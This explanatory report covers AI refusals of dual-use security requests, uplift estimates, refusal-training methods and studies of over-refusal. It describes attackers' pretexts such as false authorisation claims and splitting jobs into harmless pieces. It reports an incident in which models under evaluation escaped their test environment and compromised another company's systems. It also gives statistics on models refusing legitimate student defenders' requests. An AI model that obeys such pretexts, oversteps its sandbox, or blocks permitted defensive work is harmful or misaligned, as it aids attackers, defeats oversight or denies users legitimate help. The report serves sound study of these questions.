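# Harmful requests presented as security training: how well AI refusals hold, and what capability uplift counts as meaningful

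## Dual-use security requests, refusals and uplift

People who defend computer networks and people who attack them ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, for many of the same things. These requests are called dual-use because the answers can help both groups. For example, a company trainer might ask for a fake email that looks like a notice from the payroll office, send it to staff, and teach the ones who click. A fraudster could ask for the same email in exactly the same words and use it to steal the staff's passwords.

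Phishing messages impersonate a trusted sender to get something out of the reader. According to *Introducing Phish Scale*, from the US standards agency NIST, many organisations run phishing simulations, in which they send fake phishing emails to their own employees, and security chiefs use the click rates to judge whether the training works. Dawkins and Jacobs, in *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, say the purpose is to prepare staff for real phishing. Trainers, like fraudsters, therefore have little use for a clumsy fake, and for roughly the same reason.

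### Why lawful security work needs attackers' techniques

Phishing simulations are a small part of a large security-testing industry. In a penetration test, an organisation pays people to break into its systems and report how they did it, so that it can find weaknesses before an attacker does. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *CHECK penetration testing*, defines the method as an attempt to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might."

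Longer exercises set two groups against each other. NIST's glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach* defines the red team as a group authorised to emulate an attacker and the blue team as the group that defends the organisation's systems, sometimes with a neutral white team as referee. Students and hobbyists practise in capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), where they break into deliberately vulnerable systems to retrieve a hidden token. *CTF Events* (2021), a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, covers the use of these competitions in education and recreation worldwide. Much of this practice takes place on a cyber range, a simulated network where an attack can do no damage.

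The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires designated financial firms to undergo a "threat-led" penetration test at least every three years, on the live systems that support their critical functions. FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, gives the legal definition of this test as one that "mimics the tactics, techniques and procedures of real-life threat actors", so these firms need testers who can do what criminal attackers do.

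Under the same law, a regulator validates the scope of the test, and the testers must be accredited or follow a formal code of conduct and carry professional indemnity insurance. A chatbot receives only a sentence claiming authority, which anybody can type. A training pretext is a false claim that a harmful request is for security training, authorised testing, research or a competition.

The requests can concern any stage of an intrusion. The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue that currently sorts attackers' behaviour into fifteen goals. The first goals are gathering information about the target and acquiring resources. The next is initial access, meaning entry to the network, which is the usual purpose of a phishing email. Later goals include keeping a foothold, gaining higher permissions, hiding, and stealing account names and passwords. The last are stealing data and damaging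 systems.

Lateral movement, which is in the later part of that list, is an intruder's progress from the first compromised machine to others in the same network. MITRE's *Lateral Movement* explains that an intruder often has to explore the network to find the real target and pass through several systems and accounts to reach it. Blue teams regularly ask about lateral movement because they can't spot it without knowing what it looks like.

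### Refusal training and uplift

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that its developer's policy forbids. It differs from filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs.

Developers usually start from a detailed written policy and train the model on examples derived from it (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*). Although the policy can distinguish a trainer from a fraudster, a model that sees only identical words from both cannot tell them apart, so it will sometimes help the fraudster and sometimes refuse the trainer. Declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal.

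Uplift is the improvement in what a person can do with a model over what the same person could do without it. The person without the model may still use other tools, such as web search, existing hacking tools or perhaps an older model, and studies differ on which of these they include in the baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a baseline of attackers who make little or no use of AI. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls for measuring the added risk compared with the tools an actor already has, which in late 2026 include last year's models. The same new model will look more dangerous against a baseline without AI than against one with it.

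Uplift depends as much on the actor as on the baseline. CSIS describes a ladder that each actor has already partly built from money, skill, staff and access, with AI supplying some of the missing rungs. A novice is missing most of the rungs, while a state agency may already have every rung a chatbot could supply.

There are also different kinds of uplift. Capability uplift lets someone do what they could not do before, while throughput uplift lets them do what they already could, but faster, cheaper or more often. A fluent phishing email gives a new capability to a fraudster who cannot write the victims' language, but only saves time for one who writes it well. Murray and colleagues divide uplift slightly differently, into a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and access to bigger or better-defended targets.

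How much uplift is too much remains unsettled. Developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory, and many of these depend on whether a model gives "significant" or "material" uplift. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the AI developers' industry body, acknowledges that "significant" has no agreed meaning.

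### Whether the model answers, and whether the answer matters

Whether a model will answer a harmful request presented as security training is a separate question from whether the answer would help the person who gets it, but people often treat evidence on one as evidence on the other. Someone who gets a chatbot to write a phishing email by posing as a trainer has shown that the model's refusal can be bypassed. Testing whether the email helps a fraudster requires a different experiment, with a comparison group and a baseline.

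A simple relation connects the two:

added expected harm = attempts × chance the model helps × increase in success if it does × harm per success

The harm a model adds is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it. Suppose attackers make N attempts, each succeeds with probability p₀ without the model, and each success does harm H. The expected harm without the model is N × p₀ × H. If the model helps with each attempt with probability r, and its help raises the chance of success to p₁, the expected harm becomes N × [(1 − r) × p₀ + r × p₁] × H. The difference is N × r × (p₁ − p₀) × H. Refusal training aims to lower r, while p₁ − p₀ is the uplift, or at least the part of it that makes an attack more likely to succeed.

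Other authors use similar factors. Murray and colleagues build their risk models from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. Linder and colleagues estimate the offensive value of a single answer by multiplying the increase in the chance of success by the harm.

Some invented figures show how the two questions interact. Assume 1,000 attempts and $100,000 of harm per success throughout, and vary only the model's readiness to help and the uplift:

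| | Small uplift: success rises by 0.01 percentage points | Large uplift: success rises by 20 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Model usually helps (90% of attempts) | $9,000 | $18 million |
| Model usually refuses (helps in 2%) | $200 | $400,000 |

A refusal that fails 90% of the time costs $9,000 when the answer adds almost nothing, while one that fails only 2% of the time costs $400,000, about 44 times as much, when the answer adds a lot. The rate at which pretexts succeed is therefore not enough to judge the risk without knowing how much the answer adds. In the small-uplift column, cutting the failure rate from 90% to 2% saves $8,800, which a modest amount of over-refusal among honest trainers could easily cancel out. In the large-uplift column, the same change saves $17.6 million, so honest users would have to lose a great deal before stricter training looked like a bad trade.

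The relation is a simplification, and it strains in a few places that matter.

The chance that the model helps has to be measured over a person's whole effort, not a single message. If a model complies with one try in fifty, and the tries are independent, about a third of the people who try twenty times will succeed at least once. Linder and colleagues also point to attackers who split a job into small pieces that each look harmless. The model may then help with nearly all of the job without ever receiving the request it was trained to refuse.

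The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't change the number of attempts, but throughput uplift increases it. If easier drafting doubles the attempts from 1,000 to 2,000, and 1% of them succeed unaided, the extra thousand do $1 million of harm, far more than the $9,000 in the table, even though no single attack has improved. So the fact that an email is no better than one the fraudster could have written is less reassuring than it sounds.

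In the nine attack scenarios that Murray and colleagues studied, AI raised the estimated harm through the number of attackers and attempts as well as through success rates and damage, and no one factor dominated. The estimates come from experts and simulated experts, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than about probabilities. These quantities are also the least certain terms in the relation, and neither a refusal test nor an uplift study measures them. An average for harm per success also obscures the fact that a small fraction of attacks accounts for most of the total damage.

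### What people disagree about

Refusals that can be broken can still reduce misuse by slowing attackers down. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written with the UK AI Security Institute, applies this argument to a hypothetical developer. Testers measure how many hours it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer then compares those hours with an estimate of how long novices are willing to spend on an attack, where a novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. With each added hour, some novices give up. A sensible attacker won't use the model if getting past the safeguards takes more time than the answer saves.

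This method has not yet been used in a real deployment, and refusal training is only one of the safeguards it includes, alongside filters, identity checks and account bans. Friction prevents little harm where the uplift is small, because a fraudster who gives up on the chatbot can still write the phishing email by hand. It prevents more harm where the task is hard without the model, but attackers then have more reason to persist.

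In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study from Scale AI, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) argue that refusals hinder defenders more than attackers. Defenders have to use attackers' vocabulary to do their jobs, and they tend to work in organisations that allow only mainstream models. Attackers can choose a model without refusal training, or train the refusals out of one. The study uses requests that student blue teams made during a US collegiate defence competition. All of them were legitimate, so the study is good evidence of over-refusal, but it can't show how many attackers the same refusals turned away. Refusals would also still hinder attackers who switch to unrestricted models if those models are worse. Campbell and colleagues want developers to measure wrongly refused defenders alongside wrongly helped attackers, not to abolish refusals.

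A third view is that the material is public anyway. Linder and colleagues, most of them at the security company Irregular, come closest to this view. They grade requests by the expertise that a correct answer displays, from that of a layperson to that of a specialist with ten or more years in the field, and they note that answers at the simple end may add little to what an internet search provides. That seems right for a generic phishing email. The argument is weaker for requests that call for more expertise, and it leaves out the work of finding public material, choosing among it and adapting it to one target. The Frontier Model Forum counts a meaningful reduction in the time, resources or expertise an unskilled attacker needs as serious assistance.

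All of these arguments are about models that only produce text. Models increasingly run commands and work through tasks by themselves, which makes the public availability of information irrelevant, since a web page about lateral movement cannot carry it out. CSIS recounts an incident, disclosed by OpenAI on July 21, 2026, in which models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, raised their own privileges, moved across systems and compromised the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. The incident bears on the size of the uplift, because a person who gets such a model to cooperate has most of an intrusion done for them, while a chatbot's user receives only advice. It is not evidence of how well refusals hold against a pretext, since nobody had used one on the models. Linder and colleagues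 suggest that a refusal policy could allow help with a technique while forbidding the model to carry it out.

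## How models are trained to refuse, and how policies sort security requests

Refusal training starts from a written policy, which can be a general account of how a developer wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "our formal framework for model behavior." Narrower content policies cover particular kinds of harm, such as help with crime or the exposure of private data, and the developer turns these into the examples and scoring rules used to train the model.

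Developers write such documents partly for their own protection. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) said it aimed to prevent serious harm, but also to protect itself "from legal and reputational harm." A developer with that second aim may want its model to refuse to write a crude phishing email that would add almost nothing to what a fraudster can already do, only because a news story about it would look bad. So a refusal doesn't always mean the developer thinks the answer would be dangerous.

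### From a written policy to a trained model

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to handle sensitive requests. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating worked examples. To make these examples, the team gives a reasoning model (one that writes out its working before it answers) a sensitive request and the policy for that category of request, and tells it to consult the policy first. They record both the working and the answer. Another model with access to the policy judges the answers, and the team discards the examples whose answers it marks as unsafe.

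The team then removes the policy from the request and trains the new model on the remaining request, the reasoning and the answer. Because the reasoning refers to the policy, the new model learns to reason from rules that are no longer in its input. OpenAI calls this method deliberative alignment and had already used it for its o1 and o3 models.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers to sensitive requests, other models score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In older refusal training, the score depends on whether the model refused when it should have.

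Finally, the developer tests the trained model on a fresh set of requests, and automated or human graders mark the answers. The set has to include both harmful and harmless requests because "a model can be safe if it refuses everything," as OpenAI writes in *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a short public version of the same work. Both kinds of error have been hard to eliminate. When OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, it wrote that models "still comply with malicious prompts, overrefuse benign queries" and are vulnerable to jailbreaks, messages designed to get past a model's refusals.

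Training makes a model more or less likely to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of text, but it doesn't give the model rules to look up. The model may therefore either refuse or answer an unusually phrased request. Yuan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to older training, which taught models when to refuse but much less about what makes an answer unsafe.

### What the model has to go on

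A model receives the user's message, the earlier conversation, any instructions from the company that built the app, and whatever files or search results the app passes along. It receives the user's identity, the contract for a penetration test or the name of the target network's owner only as text that somebody has typed or pasted, so it cannot distinguish a genuine letter of authorisation from a competent forgery.

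The models that score answers during training have the same limitation. In OpenAI's set-up, they base their scores only on the request and the final response, so more training cannot remove the limitation. The developer can only choose how the trained model treats everyone who sends the same text.

Helping does more good than harm on average when q × B is greater than (1 − q) × H, where q is the share of senders who are honest, B is the benefit of helping an honest sender, and H is the harm the answer adds when the sender is dishonest. If H is 100 times B, more than 99% of senders must be honest. If the answer adds so little harm that H is no bigger than B, a bare majority is enough.

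A claim of authorisation should affect the decision only if it changes q, meaning that honest people make the claim more often than dishonest people do. But anyone can easily make the claim. Once attackers learn that it works, they will make it too, and a smaller share of the people making it will be honest.

Ownership of the target is a particular difficulty for agents, which are models that can run tools and act on other systems. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* proposes criteria for when an agent should refuse an offensive task and applies them to eight leading models in web-based scenarios. Six of the eight never refused to look for vulnerabilities in real systems. It is harder to say how many of these requests they should have refused, because looking for vulnerabilities is ordinary work for a tester whose client has agreed to it and the first step of a break-in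 for anyone else.

### Limited help and safe completions

A model can also help with part of a request. Someone who asks for a convincing fake payroll email might get the email, a flat refusal, or an explanation of how staff can recognise such messages. OpenAI's older training taught the model either to comply fully or to refuse, depending largely on how harmful the user's purpose appeared to be.

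Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a question about the electrical equipment needed to set off a firework from a distance. The person asking might be planning a public display or building a bomb. OpenAI's o3, which had gone through refusal training, gave a full technical answer when the question was worded neutrally. It refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious, although the question asked for exactly the same information.

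With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI began to judge the safety of the answer rather than the apparent intent of the question, an approach it calls safe completions. The worked examples now train the model to respond in three ways. It answers harmless requests in full. If the policy restricts a subject without banning it, the model gives general guidance without operational detail. If no part of the request is safe to fulfil, it declines, gives a short reason and suggests alternatives. When asked the firework question, GPT-5 withheld the specifications, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for the user's supplier.

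The scoring changed as well. One model scores each answer for safety, s, from 0 for a severe or definite breach of the policy to 1 for full compliance. Another scores its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1, and gives credit for useful alternatives as well as for direct answers. The reward is the product:

reward = h × s

Some invented scores show how this works for a dual-use request.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
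|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General explanation plus a borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

A clearly dangerous answer gets no reward, however useful it is, and a flat refusal gets little, so training encourages the model to find something safe to offer. The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the two scores. Because minor breaches lose only part of the safety score, an answer that slightly breaks the policy can still outscore one that follows it, if the extra detail makes it helpful enough. How often that happens depends on how much the safety model lowers the score for borderline answers.

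OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 sensitive requests sampled from real ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. More than half concerned what OpenAI calls illicit wrongdoing, which includes cybersecurity. A model sorted the requests into benign, dual-use and malicious from their wording alone. GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful.

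These two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the whole 9 points can't be attributed to safe completions. Yuan and colleagues therefore built a second pair that differed only in safety method. The safe-completion model again did better on dual-use requests and about as well on malicious ones overall. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit wrongdoing, the category that includes malicious hacking and fraud, though the team thought the additional failures were probably less severe.

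The evidence on severity is better in biology, where the team ran 620 requests related to dangerous biological information. Graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of the unsafe answers from the newer GPT-5 Thinking.

The automated graders in the main test applied OpenAI's own policy, which training had rewarded the models for following. The team also asked human reviewers, who did not see the policy, to judge answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers as safe and 85% of o3's. In the controlled pair the figures were 90% and 87%, which the team treats as matched on safety. The reviewers had a much clearer preference on helpfulness, finding GPT-5 Thinking's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%. This evidence suggests that the method most clearly benefits people whose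 requests would have been refused under the old training.

Yuan and colleagues write that attackers "camouflage malicious goals behind legitimate-seeming pretexts", such as security research and coursework, and then push the model from general discussion towards specifics. Safe completions should help at that second step, because the reward for actionable detail falls whatever reason the user gave. But the test requests came from ordinary traffic, and the team did not report separate results for cybersecurity or for users who kept rewording a request until it worked. The 9-point gain is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works against users who lie persistently.

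The method also suits some security requests better than others. A student who asks how intruders move through a network can learn a good deal from a general explanation without commands. But a trainer who asks for a phishing simulation needs a finished email, so the middle option of a general description is nearly useless and mostly amounts to a more polite refusal.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, seems to have moved in a similar direction. As Yuan and colleagues note, Anthropic's February 2025 documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes training that favored responses that both comply with policy and are more helpful, though without a combined score like OpenAI's.

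### Sorting by intent, topic or technical content

A policy has to specify which features of a request the model, or the people who grade it, should consider. The most obvious is the user's stated purpose. It carries some information, since a person who announces a plan to rob a company has given the model a good reason to stop. Under OpenAI's revised policy on wrongdoing, the model should still refuse a user who expresses a clear intention to cause harm, even when it would give the same information to anyone else.

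A stated innocent purpose deserves less weight than a stated malicious one, because any criminal can claim to be a trainer but few people falsely claim to be criminals. A policy could reasonably have a model refuse an otherwise acceptable request when the user declares malicious intent, without letting a declared good purpose justify a request the model would otherwise refuse. Training a model to do this is difficult because in most conversations a helpful assistant should pay attention to the user's stated purpose.

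Sorting requests by topic avoids relying on users' claims about who they are. If a developer forbids all help with lateral movement, the rule applies whether the user claims to be a teacher or a tester. But it also hinders defenders, since a blue team that wants to detect lateral movement would get the same refusal as an intruder.

Requests on the same topic can also differ in risk. Linder and colleagues compare two almost identical requests to make a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a specialised network device. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and two other standard models of attacks put both requests in the same category, but the experts who worked with Linder and colleagues distinguished between them. On Windows, the task is fairly common among legitimate users, takes about a year of experience and carries low risk. On the network device, it is uncommon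 and needs an expert, and security software is less likely to detect the result, so the experts rated the risk as medium.

The remaining approach sorts requests by technical content, meaning what the answer would do, regardless of who wants it or why. In safe completions, one form of this approach, graders examine the answer the model wrote. Linder and colleagues instead rate what would follow if the model carried out the request fully and correctly. Developers can use this method to guide a decision before the model has written anything, but they can't give credit for a partial answer unless they add partial answers to the list of options, which Linder and colleagues suggest as an extension.

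### Irregular's five dimensions

The framework that Linder and colleagues published in February 2026 rates each request on five dimensions. The first two concern the harm an answer could do, the last two concern its value to defenders, and the third, technical complexity, bears on both. In their main example, an agent already has login details for a company's cloud storage. The user asks it to find files that probably contain passwords, copy them elsewhere and erase the records of the activity.

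| Dimension | What the raters judge | Scale | Rating of the cloud-storage request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of the whole attack the model would carry out | Four levels, from almost none to near-full automation | Meaningful: the model does core technical work, but other steps remain |
| Offensive risk | The harm that could follow if the user is malicious | Five levels, from negligible to catastrophic | Medium |
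| Technical complexity | The expertise that a correct answer displays | Four levels, from layperson to expert | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Four levels, from negligible to essential | Limited |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such a request | Five levels, from extremely rare to extremely common | Low |

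The reasons for the ratings are fairly intuitive. Stolen passwords can give access to other systems, which raises the risk, but searching storage by file name is routine cloud administration and takes little skill. An auditor or incident responder might occasionally have reason to do something similar, but honest users rarely need to search every storage area for passwords and then delete the logs.

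Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two versions of this request, which asked for identical actions and differed only in the introductory text before the instructions. All three models refused one version and complied with the other. The company Irregular attributes the difference entirely to stated intent in its summary of the research, *Same Request, Different Outcome*.

Linder and colleagues describe this result as the effect of adding an openly malicious preamble. On that description, the models would do the work and refused only when the user declared a bad purpose, so an attacker would have gained as much by stating no purpose as by lying about it. This is arguably worse than being fooled by a good excuse, because the technical content alone, which included log deletion, did not trigger a refusal. However, one request tested on three models is only an illustration and can't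 establish a failure rate. The pair also cannot show whether, or by how much, a false claim of authorisation helps with a request that models refuse by default.

Both versions get the same ratings under the framework and therefore the same decision. The framework does not prescribe a policy, so that decision depends on the developer. The strictest policy in the paper allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. A model following that policy would refuse both versions of the cloud-storage request because the risk is too high. Irregular warns that the same policy would probably block many useful defensive requests. For instance, it would block both start-up requests because the raters gave each a negligible defensive benefit, even though they considered the Windows one fairly common and low in risk. A policy that used all five dimensions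 could allow the Windows request.

In their framework, Linder and colleagues assess harm for a single answer, reasoning that capable attackers are few and that one answer in the wrong hands can do a great deal of damage. They assess defensive value across all users, because it builds up from many small pieces of everyday work. A common task with modest benefits can therefore qualify for a lenient policy, while a rare one needs a stronger justification.

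Legitimate attack simulations fit awkwardly into the framework of Linder and colleagues, who accept that carrying out an attack can help defenders by testing their defences. One of their examples, a request for a simulated theft of documents as part of a company's security assessment, gets the top rating for complexity. The raters ignored the stated reason, as they did throughout, so an honest tester gains nothing by explaining the job. A red team's requests are also rarer than a system administrator's. The framework treats rarity as a weak sign of malice and as a reason to expect that a refusal will inconvenience fewer people, and both favour refusing the tester.

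#### Expert judgement, one request at a time

Linder and colleagues asked security practitioners to write benign, dual-use and malicious requests and to rate them while ignoring stated intent. They then looked for pairs of requests that were similar but seemed to deserve different decisions, and redefined or dropped rating dimensions until the remaining ones could distinguish such pairs. They present the result as a synthesis of expert judgement and don't claim that it is an objective measurement.

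The experts mostly agreed about how much of an attack an answer would carry out. They agreed less about complexity, and split over whether extracting data from one Windows file takes an apprentice's skill or a practitioner's. Their estimates of how often legitimate users make a request were highly subjective, because each expert drew on the organisations where they had worked. Linder and colleagues recommend using usage data to estimate this frequency and several raters for the other dimensions. A developer would need automatic rating to apply the framework to millions of conversations, but they leave that to future work.

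Even good data on legitimate use wouldn't show how often attackers make the same requests. Suppose 100 honest users a day make each of two requests, but one attacker a day makes the first and fifty make the second. The framework gives both requests the same frequency rating, although refusing the second would stop far more attackers for each honest user it inconvenienced. Linder and colleagues recognise this and suggest adding the expected frequency of illegitimate use, since the ratio between the two frequencies may matter more than either one. Data on illegitimate use would be harder to collect, because attackers don't label their requests.

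The framework also rates requests one at a time, so even perfect ratings can miss a job an attacker has split into pieces, as happened in GTG-1002, an espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Linder and colleagues therefore want to pair the framework with controls that assess many requests together.

Technical complexity is only a rough proxy for uplift because it doesn't account for the expertise of the person asking. Linder and colleagues propose also measuring the gap between the user's expertise and the expertise in the answer, but they concede that a single request often doesn't reveal what the user can already do.

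### OpenAI's rules on educational and authorised work

Under OpenAI's earlier policy on wrongdoing, the model refused outright any request that sought, or came too close to seeking, "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues report that in 2025 the company replaced this with a test of whether the response provides "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action." Graders consider whether the response gives step-by-step guidance, helps with troubleshooting, discloses sensitive data or supplies ideas.

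This leaves considerable room for education. In OpenAI's example, the model may answer a question about car thieves' tactics with a broad overview of commonly known methods. By the same reasoning, it could explain what lateral movement is and why intruders do it, while withholding "highly actionable or targeted support for wrongdoing." The distinction is between general and operational knowledge, and a user's claim to be a student should not change which of the two a request is for.

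The new test makes uplift part of the refusal decision, because the grader must judge whether an answer lowers a barrier compared with what the person could have done without it. The grader makes this judgment by reading the answer, without a control group for each request. A grader who underestimates what is already easy to find will call too many answers unsafe.

Meaningful facilitation is a hard standard to apply to phishing simulations. A polished email aimed at one company's staff is ready to use whether a trainer or an attacker asked for it, so a developer's rule will be wrong for some of the people who ask, whether it allows such requests or refuses them.

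OpenAI handles part of the problem by approving people instead of requests. According to its *Changelog* (2026), it began offering approved defenders two tiers of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on August 7, 2026, for "explicitly authorized engagements." Approval happens outside the conversation, where the company can review evidence that the model never receives.

The Model Spec sits above these rules, and OpenAI published a new edition on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The new edition groups its guidance under five values, including faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation, and harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around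 Five Core Values* (2026) summarises minimising harm as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

The Spec also ranks the parties who give instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within what the developer allows. A company that builds a staff-training product can therefore tell the model what the product is for, and that description carries more authority than a user's. But the company can't widen OpenAI's boundaries, and the model can't check a developer's description any better than it can check a user's.

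More reliance on judgement could help honest security workers, whose requests often make sense only in context. A long conversation about a firm's training programme, its staff and last year's click rates is better evidence of an honest purpose than a single sentence, though a patient attacker can make up those details. Under the new edition, the model should weigh the usefulness of context from earlier conversations, stored memories and tools against the risk that the context is outdated or misunderstood.

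In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the firmest prohibitions unchanged. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. Dual-use security requests are difficult cases, and they would benefit from examples where a sensible person could hesitate. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

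A written rule is only a target for training. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec." The document describes what OpenAI wants from a model, so only tests can show how closely the model complies.

One new OpenAI rule applies when a user claims that a target is just for practice. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the model should "treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even when the user describes the task as a simulation or the surroundings look like one. Developers and users cannot override the rule. An agent that follows it would not take a user's mention of a cyber range or a capture-the-flag contest as permission to be careless about damage to other systems. Mowshowitz finds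 it odd that the rule covers only side effects, since an attack's intended effects can be just as real. The exception for explicit instructions is a larger gap, because the rule does not specify whose instructions count, and a user who falsely describes a company's network as a practice range could also say that nothing on it is real.

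## What an unverified claim of authorisation does to refusals

A model can't check whether a user has permission to test a network, but the user's claim to have it can change the model's answer. If the claim makes the model more willing to help, any attacker can exploit it, and if it makes the model less willing, security workers who truthfully explain their work get less help. Researchers have found evidence of both effects, mostly in studies that differ in whether the requests were harmful.

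### Refusals in a student defence competition

The main evidence on honest users is Scale AI's *Defensive Refusal Bias*, published in March 2026. Campbell and colleagues analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student blue teams protect live systems while professional red teams attack them. Each conversation had one request and one answer. The study covered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

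The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. The paper counts outright refusals, deflections and answers too generic to be useful as refusals, although Campbell's (2026) summary on Scale's website, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes the 12.2% as outright refusals alone.

The team then checked each request against two word lists. One contained eleven terms that attackers use, such as "exploit" and "payload". The other contained signs of authorisation, such as a mention of the blue team or the competition.

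| Requests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| With offensive vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without offensive vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With an authorisation claim | 21.8% |
| Without an authorisation claim | 11.6% |
| With both offensive vocabulary and a claim | 50.0% |
| With offensive vocabulary but no claim | 28.7% |

Refusal rates also varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (changing a computer's settings to make it harder to break into), 34.3% of those about malware analysis and none of those about reading logs. The hardening figure is the strangest, because advice on closing security holes is of little use to an attacker. Campbell adds that the models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a student described an attack already under way, but this effect disappeared when the request included offensive terms or a claim of authorisation.

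Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why a claim of authorisation might make refusal more likely. Mentioning permission may signal that the task is the kind that needs it. Or the models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, because attackers often make them falsely. To test whether the claim itself caused refusals, the team had a language model rewrite refused requests without the claim, keeping the technical content. The refusal rate on that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

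### Predicting refusals from the text

The team also trained several simple programs, called classifiers, to predict whether a model will refuse a request, each from different information. One used only the two word-list markers. Another used an embedding of the request, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

The classifiers were scored by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The embedding classifier scored 0.827, and the one with the markers for vocabulary and authorisation scored 0.572. Refused requests also tended to resemble each other. On average, the models had refused 32.7% of the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused request, and 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered one.

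Campbell and colleagues conclude that refusals depend on a request's general resemblance to harmful material rather than on a list of forbidden words, and the embedding result supports this. It gives less support to their other conclusion, that the models fail to reason about intent or authorisation. A model that did weigh intent would have to infer it from the same text, and an embedding might pick up the same clues. We would therefore expect embeddings to predict refusals well whether or not the model weighs intent.

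The markers' low score of 0.572 is also compatible with offensive terms having a large effect on refusals in the few requests that contain them. The published rates imply that only about 5% of the requests contained such a term, and that these accounted for roughly one refusal in eight. A classifier that relies on the terms has almost no information for predicting the other seven in eight.

### Problems with the competition data

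The comparison of requests with and without a claim is observational. Students may have mentioned their authorisation more often when asking for something aggressive, so the models could have been reacting to the task rather than to the claim. The requests with and without offensive terms are also different requests, although the paper's abstract calls them "semantically equivalent".

The groups are also small. By the same arithmetic as before, only about 5 or 6% of the requests, or roughly 100 to 150, carried an authorisation marker. The 50.0% refusal rate for requests with both a claim and offensive vocabulary appears to rest on about ten requests, so it could easily have been 30% or 70%. The 43.8% for system hardening is also hard to trust, because the paper doesn't give the number of requests for each task.

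The rewriting experiment should deal with the observational problem, but it used only requests that a model had already refused, so the refusal rate could only fall or stay the same. Models often respond differently to the same request on different tries, so they would probably have answered some of these requests without any rewriting. Sending the refused requests again unchanged would have shown how many. In the one example the paper prints, the new version still mentions a cybersecurity contest, so the rewriting did not fully remove the context.

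The team detected refusals by searching the answers for set phrases. To check this method, it had three people label 200 answers, and their labels matched the search results 80% of the time. The search labelled half of the answers as refusals, while the people labelled 35%, so about 35 of the 100 answers flagged by the search were not refusals, and it missed about 5 refusals among the other 100.

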